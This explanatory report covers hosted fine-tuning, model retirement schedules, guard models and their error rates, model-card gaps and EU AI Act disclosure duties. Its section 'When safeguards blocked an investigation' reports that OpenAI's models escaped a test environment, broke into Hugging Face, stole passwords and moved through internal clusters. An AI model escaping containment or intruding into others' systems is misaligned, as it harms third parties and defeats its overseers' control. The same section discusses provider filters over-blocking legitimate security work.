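### How hosted fine-tuning works

The provider trains the model, but the customer supplies the examples and decides whether the result is good enough. A typical job goes as follows.

1. The customer writes pairs of prompts and ideal answers. It holds some back, so that it can later test the model on examples that it did not see in training.
2. The customer uploads the file and chooses a base model. The provider checks the format and may screen the content.
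3. The provider trains the model. It can adjust all the weights, but a cheaper method leaves them alone and trains a small set of corrections, called an adapter, to add to them.
4. The provider may test the finished model for harmful answers before it allows deployment, as Microsoft does. The customer runs its own test on the examples it held back.
5. The provider runs the tuned model on its servers under a private name, behind its usual filters and monitoring.

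The screening in step 2 can catch a file of instructions for making weapons. The test in step 4 matters because screening is less useful against ordinary data that happens to weaken a model's refusals.

Adapters save a lot of computing. Suppose one layer of the model contains a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, or 16 million numbers. The provider can train one grid of 4,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,000, multiply them together and add the result to the original weights. The two small grids contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The provider can keep a separate adapter for each customer and share one copy of the base model among them. But an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so it is useless once that model is no longer available.

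Customers get exclusive use of a tuned model, which is weaker than ownership. OpenAI tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use", but its Services Agreement gives them no ownership of its technology. Under Google's terms for customer-run hardware, Google owns the intellectual property in a tuned Google model, but neither Google nor anyone else may use it without the customer's permission, even after the contract ends. Google does not claim ownership of the adapters that customers create, except for any Google technology already in them. Anthropic's terms treat the training examples as the customer's content but do not say who owns the tuned model.

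The customer's training examples may be worth more than the tuned model, because the customer can reuse them elsewhere. OpenAI keeps the uploaded file until the customer deletes it, according to a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. Google's 2024 terms let Google keep the examples so that it can retrain a customer's model when the available base models change.

### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

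OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026 and set 6 January 2027 as the end date for all new jobs. On 2 July 2026, it also stopped new jobs for any organisation that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. An accountancy firm that used its tuned model only in the spring tax season could have lost the right to train another.

In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI said it was closing the service because newer models follow instructions better and prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI also confirmed that it would add no new models to the service before it closes, so customers cannot use it to tune GPT-6, which came out in September.

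The service will almost entirely end soon after the last training jobs. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 in the first days of January would have less than two weeks to use its model.

Sawers reports that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini on its cloud platform in May 2026, and that Amazon offered it for Claude on Bedrock. Both services are aimed at business customers. Providers often open only some of their models to tuning, so a customer may not be able to tune the newest Gemini or Claude. In its terms, Anthropic says only that it "may offer" fine-tuning. A company that needs to change the weights of a recent model near the frontier, on its own schedule, will usually have to start from an open-weight model.

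It's unclear how many companies will miss the service. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, as arguing that a small elite trains models more than ever while everyone else works on prompts, tools and tests. In the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer who posted OpenAI's email thought the change hurt "the main appeal" of OpenAI's services.

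### A tuned model that lost its base

Suppose Tarnbrook also sells hospitals a tool that reads incoming letters and sends each one to the right department. Tarnbrook tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small, fast and cheap model, on several thousand letters that hospital clerks had sorted. Sorting letters is easy for a frontier model, but each hospital has its own departments and odd habits, which the tuned model has learned.

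On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 nano and its tuned versions would shut down on 23 October, which gave Tarnbrook six months' notice. Because Tarnbrook used its model daily, it kept the right to start new training jobs after 2 July. Customers could still tune GPT-4.1 nano itself that summer, as a developer noted in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, but any model they made would stop working in October.

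In August OpenAI listed gpt-5.4-nano as the recommended base model for customers replacing a tuned GPT-4.1 nano. Tarnbrook apparently could not have tuned it, because OpenAI's public guides listed no GPT-5 model for self-serve tuning and OpenAI had ruled out adding more models. Tarnbrook could use the replacement untuned and describe each hospital's rules in the prompt. Including 30 sample letters of 100 tokens each would add 3,000 tokens to every request. For a tool that sorts thousands of short letters a day, prompting might then be slower and more expensive than using a tuned model, even if that is not true for most customers.

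On 1 October, three weeks before Tarnbrook's deadline, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down gpt-5.4-nano, on 1 April 2027. A customer that followed the recommendation and switched on the last day would have to switch again within six months.

Tarnbrook could have retrained on GPT-4.1 mini, a larger model in the same family, which would have looked sensible in the summer, but on 14 October OpenAI announced that this model would close three months later. Tarnbrook's remaining choices would be to move the sorted letters to another provider's tuning service or to train an open-weight model, which nobody could retire. Both would require new tests, and with an open-weight model Tarnbrook would also have to run its own servers and safeguards.

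### Notice periods and forced updates

OpenAI publishes a policy on how much notice it gives before shutting down a model, and it can revise that policy. The notice period is six months for most models, three months for specialised variants and about two weeks for previews, but it can be shorter where safety requires. In August 2026 the policy did not mention image models separately, and OpenAI had given customers six months' notice that it would shut down several of them. By November OpenAI had moved image models into the three-month group, and it gave three months' notice for gpt-image-2.

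OpenAI also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. These seem to be generally available models, for which the policy promises six months, and the schedule gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. The August version of the policy promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance forced an early retirement, but the November version omits that sentence.

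Forced updates can make customers safer, because a corrected version also reaches those who never read security notices. They also leave the developer with fewer old models to monitor. Some problems lie in the model's general behaviour, which a filter may not fix. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that users resisted GPT-4o's retirement because it had become so good at catering to people's preferences.

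But most retirements on OpenAI's schedule don't look like emergency safety measures. OpenAI attributed its large round of retirements in April 2026 to reliability and to making it easier for developers to choose a model. It also lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, which it would be unlikely to offer if the model were too dangerous to run. The safety benefit comes mainly from being able to force an update when one is needed, and routine retirements every few months add less.

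Customers have to test each replacement model, because it may be better on average and still make a mistake that the old one never made, such as leaving out the dose when it shortens a list of medicines. Tarnbrook would have to run the old and new models on the same records, have doctors compare the letters, and perhaps get each hospital's approval. OpenAI recommends such comparisons, but it scheduled its own testing platform, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, eleven days before GPT-5 shuts down, so customers who relied on Evals also had to move their tests to another tool.

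If testing takes longer than the notice period, the customer has to either deploy a model it has not finished checking or switch the product off. A forced update can therefore make a particular product less safe, even if the new model is safer in general. OpenAI has sometimes responded to customer pressure over such changes. It said it restored GPT-4o in ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time to move their work, though ChatGPT is a consumer product (OpenAI, 2026).

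Customers have few contractual remedies when an update makes a model worse. If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's service can do, OpenAI will notify the customer, which then has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. Five business days is too little time to test a medical product, and leaving does not restore access to the old model.

### Closed models on the customer's own hardware

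Google sells an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which runs without an internet connection, to customers that cannot send data to an outside server. Customers can run it on their own hardware if Google approves the machines in writing. Google's published terms cover both governments and companies, and include models that Google has not released openly.

The customer may give access to the models only to staff who need it to deploy or maintain the service. It must keep access logs, restrict external storage devices and put the machines in secured rooms where visitors are escorted. If an outsider gets access, the customer must tell Google promptly. Google can immediately suspend or end the use of its models if the customer breaks these rules. When the subscription ends, the customer must delete every copy of the models.

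The contract also gives Google control over updates. A customer that operates the system itself must install each new release within 30 days of being notified. Google can stop maintaining software on a year's notice, and can require an upgrade sooner to address a serious security risk. A customer that ignores a release bears the resulting losses.

These duties give Google more control than the licence on an open-weight model gives its developer, because Google knows who has the model and the customer has promised to install Google's fixes. But Google has less practical control than over its own API. On a disconnected system that the customer operates, Google cannot watch requests for signs of abuse or quickly install a new filter, so the customer has to do both.

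A hospital could use this arrangement for scheduling and other administration. Google's terms forbid clinical use, even on the hospital's own machines, but Google might never find out if the hospital used it for diagnosis.

OpenAI's service terms also license software that customers install on their own systems. Customers may use this software only with OpenAI's services, so the licence appears to cover tools that connect to those services, not a model that runs independently. OpenAI can end the licence by written notice, and customers must then delete the software.

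## Which safety tools and documents come with a model?

If Tarnbrook runs gpt-oss-120b inside a hospital, its engineers have to install any filters themselves. Frontier developers give some filters away, mainly guard models, which check the main model's inputs or outputs.

### How a guard model works

Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, is a language model with 12 billion weights. Meta trained it to give short verdicts rather than hold conversations. The deployer's software sends it text, with or without images, and gets back either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the type of harm. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists 14 categories of harm, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, hate and self-harm.

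Tarnbrook's software could have the guard check each clinician's question before the main model receives it, each answer before the clinician sees it, or both. Checking the question stops a harmful request early, while checking only the answer gives the main model a chance to respond safely to a question that looked bad. In Meta's internal tests, input checks reduced harmful answers more than output checks did, but also led to more refusals overall.

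The guard picks its one-word verdict by assigning a probability to every possible next word, as language models do, so the deployer's software can look up how likely it was to write "unsafe". The deployer then sets a threshold, say 50%, and treats anything above it as harmful. A threshold of 20% would catch more harmful requests but also flag more harmless ones. Alibaba's guard, Qwen3Guard, has a simpler control. It can return a middle verdict, "controversial", which deployers can count as harmful by choosing strict mode.

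Adjusting the threshold doesn't help if the categories don't fit the product. One of Meta's categories is "specialized advice", which includes medical advice. A discharge letter that tells a patient how to take a blood thinner is medical advice, so Tarnbrook would have to ignore that category or have its letters routinely flagged. The category wouldn't protect patients much either, because it identifies medical advice without assessing whether the advice is good, and so would miss an omitted drug allergy.

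### What errors cost in a million requests

Suppose hospitals send Tarnbrook's assistant 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), by the makers of a small guard model, gives error rates for an earlier version that checks inputs. That version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 905 of the harmful requests, miss 95, and wrongly flag 42,957 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

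On the makers' own test sets, 91.8% of the prompts the guard flagged were harmful. The percentage would be lower for the same guard in a hospital, where a much smaller share of prompts are harmful.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared several older guards on identical items. The table applies its error rates to the same million requests.

| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Share of flagged requests that are harmful |
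|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 891 | 109 | 130,869 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 655 | 345 | 47,952 | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 498 | 502 | 37,962 | 1.3% |

ShieldGemma raised the fewest false alarms here but missed half of the harmful items. WildGuard caught most of them but wrongly flagged more than one in eight harmless requests. General-purpose models raised more false alarms than any of the three, wrongly flagging 32.9% of harmless items on average.

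These false-alarm figures may be too high for ordinary traffic, because testers often choose harmless items that look harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about deepfake detectors, to which the same arithmetic applies. It also calculates that if a better detector caught 90% of attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless cases, 47.4% of its alarms would be real. When harms are rare, cutting false alarms therefore raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few attacks does.

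The effect of a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it blocks the request, a doctor loses an answer and may stop using the assistant. If it sends the request to a human reviewer who takes one minute over each, the 43,862 requests flagged in the first example would take 731 hours. A second automatic check would reduce that time. Suppose a slower, more accurate model re-examines the flagged requests, clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the harmful requests flagged. The reviewer would then have about 1,720 requests to read, half of them harmful, which would take 29 hours. However, the second check would miss another 45 harmful requests, bringing the total missed to 140.

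Not every request a guard misses leads to harm, because the main model may still refuse it. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that many of the requests guards catch would have failed anyway, so a count of 905 catches overstates what a guard adds.

### The guards that developers give away

Meta, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba all publish guard models. Recent tests of these models use different data, so the scores below are only roughly comparable. Most are F1 scores for checking outputs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The result for Llama Guard 4 comes from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), by the makers of a rival guard. The entries on fixed categories come from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that catalogues guard models.

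| Guard | Licence | Released | Deployer can write the rules | Recent test on outputs | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Llama 4 licence | April 2025 | No | Missed 69% of harmful outputs, with 5% false alarms (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) | Still offered; no successor listed by September 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | October 2025 | Yes | F1 of 80.9 for the smaller version (*HaloGuard 2.0*) | New ready-made rules in March 2026 |
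| ShieldGemma (Google) | Older Gemma terms | 2024 | No | F1 of 65.6 for the largest version (*HaloGuard 2.0*) | 2026 tests still use the 2024 version |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | OpenMDW 1.1 plus older Gemma terms | June 2026 | Yes | F1 of 80.2 (*HaloGuard 2.0*) | Newest of the five |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | 2025 | No | F1 of 83.6 for the middle version (*HaloGuard 2.0*) | 2026 tests still use the 2025 version |

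Alibaba's own team produced the scores for both Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, so a neutral test is useful. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who don't sell guards, tested 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, speed and price. On 1,400 prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, so Alibaba's guard does seem to be good.

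The result of zero false alarms calls for some caution, though, because the test had only 300 harmless prompts and the researchers left out borderline cases. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 300. At that rate, Tarnbrook would get nearly 10,000 false alarms in its million requests.

Tarnbrook might not need a separate guard, because it already runs gpt-oss-120b and could also use it to screen prompts. When Waibl and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to judge the same test prompts, it caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms, though it took 0.72 seconds per prompt against Qwen3Guard's 0.19. That is far better than the average for general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag*, so results depend heavily on the model and the test items. The risk of using one model for both jobs is that a trick that fools it when it screens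 a prompt may also fool it when it answers.

Tools built specifically to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, did much worse. Every one of these tools wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless prompts written in a jailbreak style. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues think such tools react to the form of an attack rather than the user's intent.

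#### Writing the rules instead of training them in

A conventional guard learns its rules from thousands of examples that its developer has labelled safe or unsafe, not from a written policy, so changing the rules means training it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a different method. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it with the text to be checked, and the guard returns a judgement with its reasoning. Tarnbrook could write a policy that permits descriptions of overdoses in a patient's notes but flags any request for a method of suicide, and it could change the wording the same day without retraining the guard.

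OpenAI says that, despite this flexibility, gpt-oss-safeguard can perform worse than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it is slow and expensive to run on everything. It also often mislabels content when it has to apply several policies at once. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that in OpenAI's internal test, which required the correct label under every policy, the larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

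Many small companies won't know how to write a good policy. OpenAI publishes a guide with ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI also released ready-made policies for products that teenagers use.

NVIDIA's guard has a similar mode for custom policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a question about diet supplements for lowering cholesterol, which the default rules treat as unsafe and a custom policy allows. A hospital supplier would soon run into this problem with the default rules.

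#### Licences on the guards

A guard has its own licence, which may be stricter than the main model's. NVIDIA built its guard on Google's Gemma 3, so the guard is subject to Google's older terms and list of prohibited uses as well as NVIDIA's permissive licence. Llama Guard 4 comes under the Llama 4 licence, which, read literally, would oblige Tarnbrook to display "Built with Llama" on a product whose main model came from OpenAI. EU-based companies are also banned from using multimodal Llama 4 models. The ban appears to cover Llama Guard 4 because it handles images, so a Dublin start-up would have no right to use Meta's main safety tool.

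Meta's safety tools have also fallen behind its models. The company now promotes its Muse models, but in September 2026 the safety menu beside *Muse Spark 1.3* still linked only to the older Llama tools. Besides Llama Guard, these include Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attacks hidden in prompts, and LlamaFirewall, which coordinates several checks. In *Llama Protections*, Meta says no single guardrail prevents every risk and tells developers to combine its tools with others.

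### Moderation services and cloud filters

A deployer can also send text to a moderation service that classifies it. OpenAI's Moderation API works this way, and Meta built Llama Guard 4 into a similar service. The deployer doesn't need to run another model, and the provider can improve the service without asking customers to install anything. But OpenAI or Meta sets the categories, and the deployer has to send its text outside the company. Tarnbrook runs an open-weight model partly to avoid this.

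Cloud filters are built into the service that hosts the main model, so requests pass through them automatically. Customers can adjust some of them, within limits like those in Google's Gemini API terms. They don't have to read a licence or install the filter, but they also can't keep an old version if an update starts blocking their work.

The price of running these checks is rarely the obstacle. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, checking a million inputs with the largest Qwen3Guard would cost about $129 if they were processed one at a time, or $4 in batches. Checking a million outputs with GPT-5.2 would cost $950. Tarnbrook's larger expense is staff time, because someone has to choose a threshold, read the flagged requests and test the guard on hospital records.

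### What developers keep for their own services

Anthropic protects its models with Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of principles. Waibl and colleagues left these classifiers out of their comparison because outside deployers can't get them as a separate tool.

OpenAI runs an internal model called Safety Reasoner, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the same approach. The two score about the same on one public test, and Safety Reasoner is slightly ahead on another. But Tarnbrook doesn't get the rest of the system OpenAI uses with its model. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out anything on the subject, then uses Safety Reasoner to examine what they find. It often starts a new model under strict policies and relaxes them as it learns what users do. In some launches, safety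 reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power. A start-up could copy the design, but it would have to pay for the computing and train its own first-stage classifiers.

Developers can't hand over account monitoring in the same way. A closed provider can notice that one customer's requests resemble an attack it saw on another account. When customers download the weights, even the developer can't make that comparison, as Meta confirms for Llama in *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Tarnbrook can monitor its own hospitals, but it won't learn that someone tried the same attack on a competitor.

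### What 500 model cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. The researchers searched the cards for words linked to 12 kinds of risk from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency. They also recorded each model's licence and whether its card referred to an acceptable use policy.

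| Feature | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Some safety-specific content | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |

Among the top 500 models, the more popular ones did not have more thorough cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many such words and Alibaba's Qwen cards using few. The analysis left out the hundreds of thousands of lower-ranked models, whose cards may or may not be less thorough.

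The keyword method measures whether a card mentions a subject, not whether it contains anything useful about it, and some keywords match unrelated text. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers include any form of "capability", and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. A card that advertises a model's "multilingual capabilities" therefore counts under both headings, the two most common in the study, with 256 and 288 models. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene content, so a card that mentions synthetic training data would count there.

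The search can also miss good documentation, because a short card that links to a long report will score badly. OpenAI's detailed safety tests for gpt-oss, for example, are in a separate paper. Still, the 75.2% seems to be based on this generous word list. If it is, about a quarter of the most popular models had cards that didn't contain any of the listed words, even by accident.

The figure for acceptable use policies depends heavily on whether Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen is counted. Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would nearly double the share of models with one, to about 40%. Leaving it out was reasonable, because somebody who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 may never learn that the policy exists, and US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms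 that a user had no real notice of.

The study found that many of the cards that do discuss safety give only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content. They don't include what the developer tested, how the model failed or under what conditions it failed to refuse harmful requests. Tarnbrook could only repeat such a warning to the hospital.

Many model cards also don't say which other models' outputs the developer used for training. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's refusals, biases and blind spots. A fine-tuner who doesn't know about this training won't know where to look for them.

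### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard form, which they call a safety card, to go with every open-weight model. It would ask the developer for:

- the base model, and any other model that supplied training data or feedback
- the methods of safety training, and whether humans or AI systems judged the answers
- how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks
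- how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards
- known failures, and anything the developer did not test

The form has separate questions on medical content, including whether the developer tested the model on cases of medical harm. It also tells fine-tuners to rerun the safety tests instead of copying the original card. The researchers propose combining the card with a standard list of forbidden uses and a rewritten Apache licence that makes the list binding. Laws already require some developers to produce similar documents, but many open-weight models are exempt.

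One objection that Chae and colleagues consider is that compulsory disclosure has a poor record. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in 2011 that notices such as privacy statements cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. Chae and colleagues reply that most of these notices address consumers, whereas engineers read model cards. This reply is fair for a company like Tarnbrook, which has engineers and a reason to read the cards, but less convincing for a hobbyist who downloads a model to build a chatbot.

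A second objection is that developers would be assessing their own work. A company can tick "red-team testing conducted" after spending one afternoon trying to break its model. The researchers accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models, but the form itself can't make either happen. In response to worries about research freedom, they say that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty. They also admit that licence violations would be hard to detect.

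The form has two further problems that get less attention. First, it includes a field for the most effective way to bypass a model's safeguards and the effort it takes. Fine-tuners could use that information to test their own versions, but the card is public, so anyone who wants an unsafe model could use it too. Second, numerical test results are optional, while the history of the model's training is strongly recommended. Tarnbrook would probably put the test results first, because it can check a measured refusal rate again after fine-tuning, while a list of ancestor models only suggests what to check.

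No one has yet measured whether better model cards reduce harm. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with thorough documentation and models with little.

### When safeguards blocked an investigation

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected passwords and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment.

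Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder had left, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried frontier models, which CBS News identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, through commercial APIs. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The timing may have made blocking more likely, because Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 with stronger cybersecurity safeguards on 30 June, about two weeks earlier, according to The Stack.

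Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours a job it says would usually take days. No stolen passwords or attack data left its systems. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The company makes its money from open models, so it had some interest in telling the story this way. It did not say how many requests the safeguards blocked or whether it asked the providers for an exception. But it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The commentary *When Guardrails Go Wrong* went further and used the case to attack the claim that closed models with strong guardrails are what protects people from open ones.

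The case shows how a low average error rate can hide errors concentrated among a few customers. A filter might wrongly flag only 1% of harmless requests overall, and most customers, who never send attack code, may never see a false alarm. But a security team investigating a break-in sends almost nothing else, so the filter can wrongly flag nearly all of its requests. Filters for self-harm and drugs could cause the same problem for a poison centre or a psychiatric ward.

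A deployer that runs its own guard can deal with this because it knows who its users are and can write one policy for the poison centre and a stricter one for the patient-facing website. A deployer that relies on a provider's fixed filter can only reword the requests, apply for special access or move to another model. Special access can work for a hospital that plans months ahead, but a company under attack at a weekend needs an answer sooner.

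Attack code looks the same whoever sends it, so a provider that let customers switch off the cybersecurity filter would also let attackers do so. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test with such safeguards removed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that its production system-level guardrails would have detected the break-in.

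## What must developers pass downstream by law?

Contracts and licences don't require developers to tell their customers much about a model. The EU's AI Act has required more since 2 August 2025. It applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that trained it and first made it available in the EU, wherever that company is based. Companies that build the model into their own products have a right to certain information from the provider. If Tarnbrook sells its assistant to a hospital in Dublin, it can ask for this information even if its contract with the developer doesn't mention it.

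### What the developer must disclose

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended up to July 2026, lists four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The information given to those companies must provide a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

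The European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the licence and the acceptable use policy
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture, the number of weights, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure, tools and software versions needed to integrate the model
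- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it

The EU AI Act doesn't list test results among the information that providers must give customers. Article 53 requires providers to record the results and show them to the authorities on request. A provider may still have to share some results with customers to explain the model's limitations, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

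*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, commits signatories to publishing a contact point, supplying standard documentation and answering further questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is one such contact page. Signatories also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release, which should be longer than most closed models stay available.

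The code comes with a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who receives each item. The table combines the form with Article 53's rule on test results.

| Item | Downstream companies | EU authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Number of weights | A range | Exact figure for the AI Office |
| Hardware and software needed | Yes | No |
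| Origin and cleaning of training data | General description | More detail |
| Checks for illegal or biased training data | No | Yes |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | No | Yes |
| Test results | Not on the minimum list | Yes |

Article 53 also protects trade secrets and other confidential information, but it doesn't make clear whether a provider can leave out an item on the minimum list for this reason. Under the code, signatories supply the standard items subject to confidentiality rules, and the exception for trade secrets applies to further questions. Suppose Tarnbrook asks how often a model omits drug allergies when it summarises notes. A signatory has to answer if Tarnbrook needs this to understand limitations that matter for its product, but it could probably withhold the questions it used to test the model. If the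 signatory never ran such a test, this part of the code doesn't appear to require one.

Meta refused to sign the code, according to TechCentral.ie. It must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, how it does so.

### The exemption for open-source models

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare documentation for the authorities or downstream companies. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

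To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The information about use must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to integrate it. So Tarnbrook would find much of the Annex XII information on a public page, but it could not rely on the code's 14-day deadline for answers, which doesn't apply to exempt models.

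The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences count as free and open-source. Developers may require attribution. They may also restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular users, which makes the guidelines more lenient on this point than the Open Source Definition. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

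gpt-oss-120b is released under Apache 2.0, which passes this test, so its licence does not rule out the exemption. Llama 4's licence fails because its 700-million-user clause closely matches one of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms.

The guidelines don't mention revenue thresholds like the one in Kimi K3's licence, but the agreement that Moonshot requires from some companies above its threshold looks like a separate commercial licence. The Commission also treats a model as paid-for if commercial users have to pay above a certain scale. Kimi K3 therefore probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, and Moonshot would owe the full documentation even to a start-up far below the threshold. GLM-5.3 is a harder case, because Z.AI could defend its security review as a safety measure, even though only the largest companies face it.

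Such rules may also affect which models developers choose to release. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) explores this possibility mathematically.

#### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely through products built on them. The law presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Published weights don't show whether the developer assessed a model's dangers or did anything about them, so the main argument for the exemption, that open models are already transparent, is weaker for these models.

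A rough calculation suggests that gpt-oss-120b falls below the line. Training took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about 7.6 billion processor-seconds. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each processor, a plausible rate for the chips OpenAI used, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are newer and more capable, and may well be above the line. If they are, a more permissive licence would not exempt them.

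It is less clear how the law classifies Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta derived from Muse Spark. The European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as the same model. If Muse Spark poses systemic risk and Meta made Glimmer by compressing it, Glimmer might fall into the same category despite its size and its Apache 2.0 licence. If Meta instead trained a new small model on Muse Spark's outputs, the computing used to train Muse Spark would not count towards the total for Glimmer's training.

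### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A fine-tuner can become the provider of its modified model and take on duties towards its own customers. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

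Suppose Tarnbrook fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on 5,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens:

6 × 116.8 billion × 15 million ≈ 10¹⁹

This overstates the total, because gpt-oss uses only some of its weights for each token. The threshold is one-third of OpenAI's estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 10²⁴, so Tarnbrook would need about 100,000 times as much training to reach it. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that most fine-tuning stays below the threshold.

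A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it doesn't. A company that used 10²³ operations to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b would be well below the threshold if it estimated the original compute from OpenAI's published processor-hours, but above the lower fixed threshold. The code's form makes this problem more likely because developers use it to give the training figure to the authorities but not to downstream companies.

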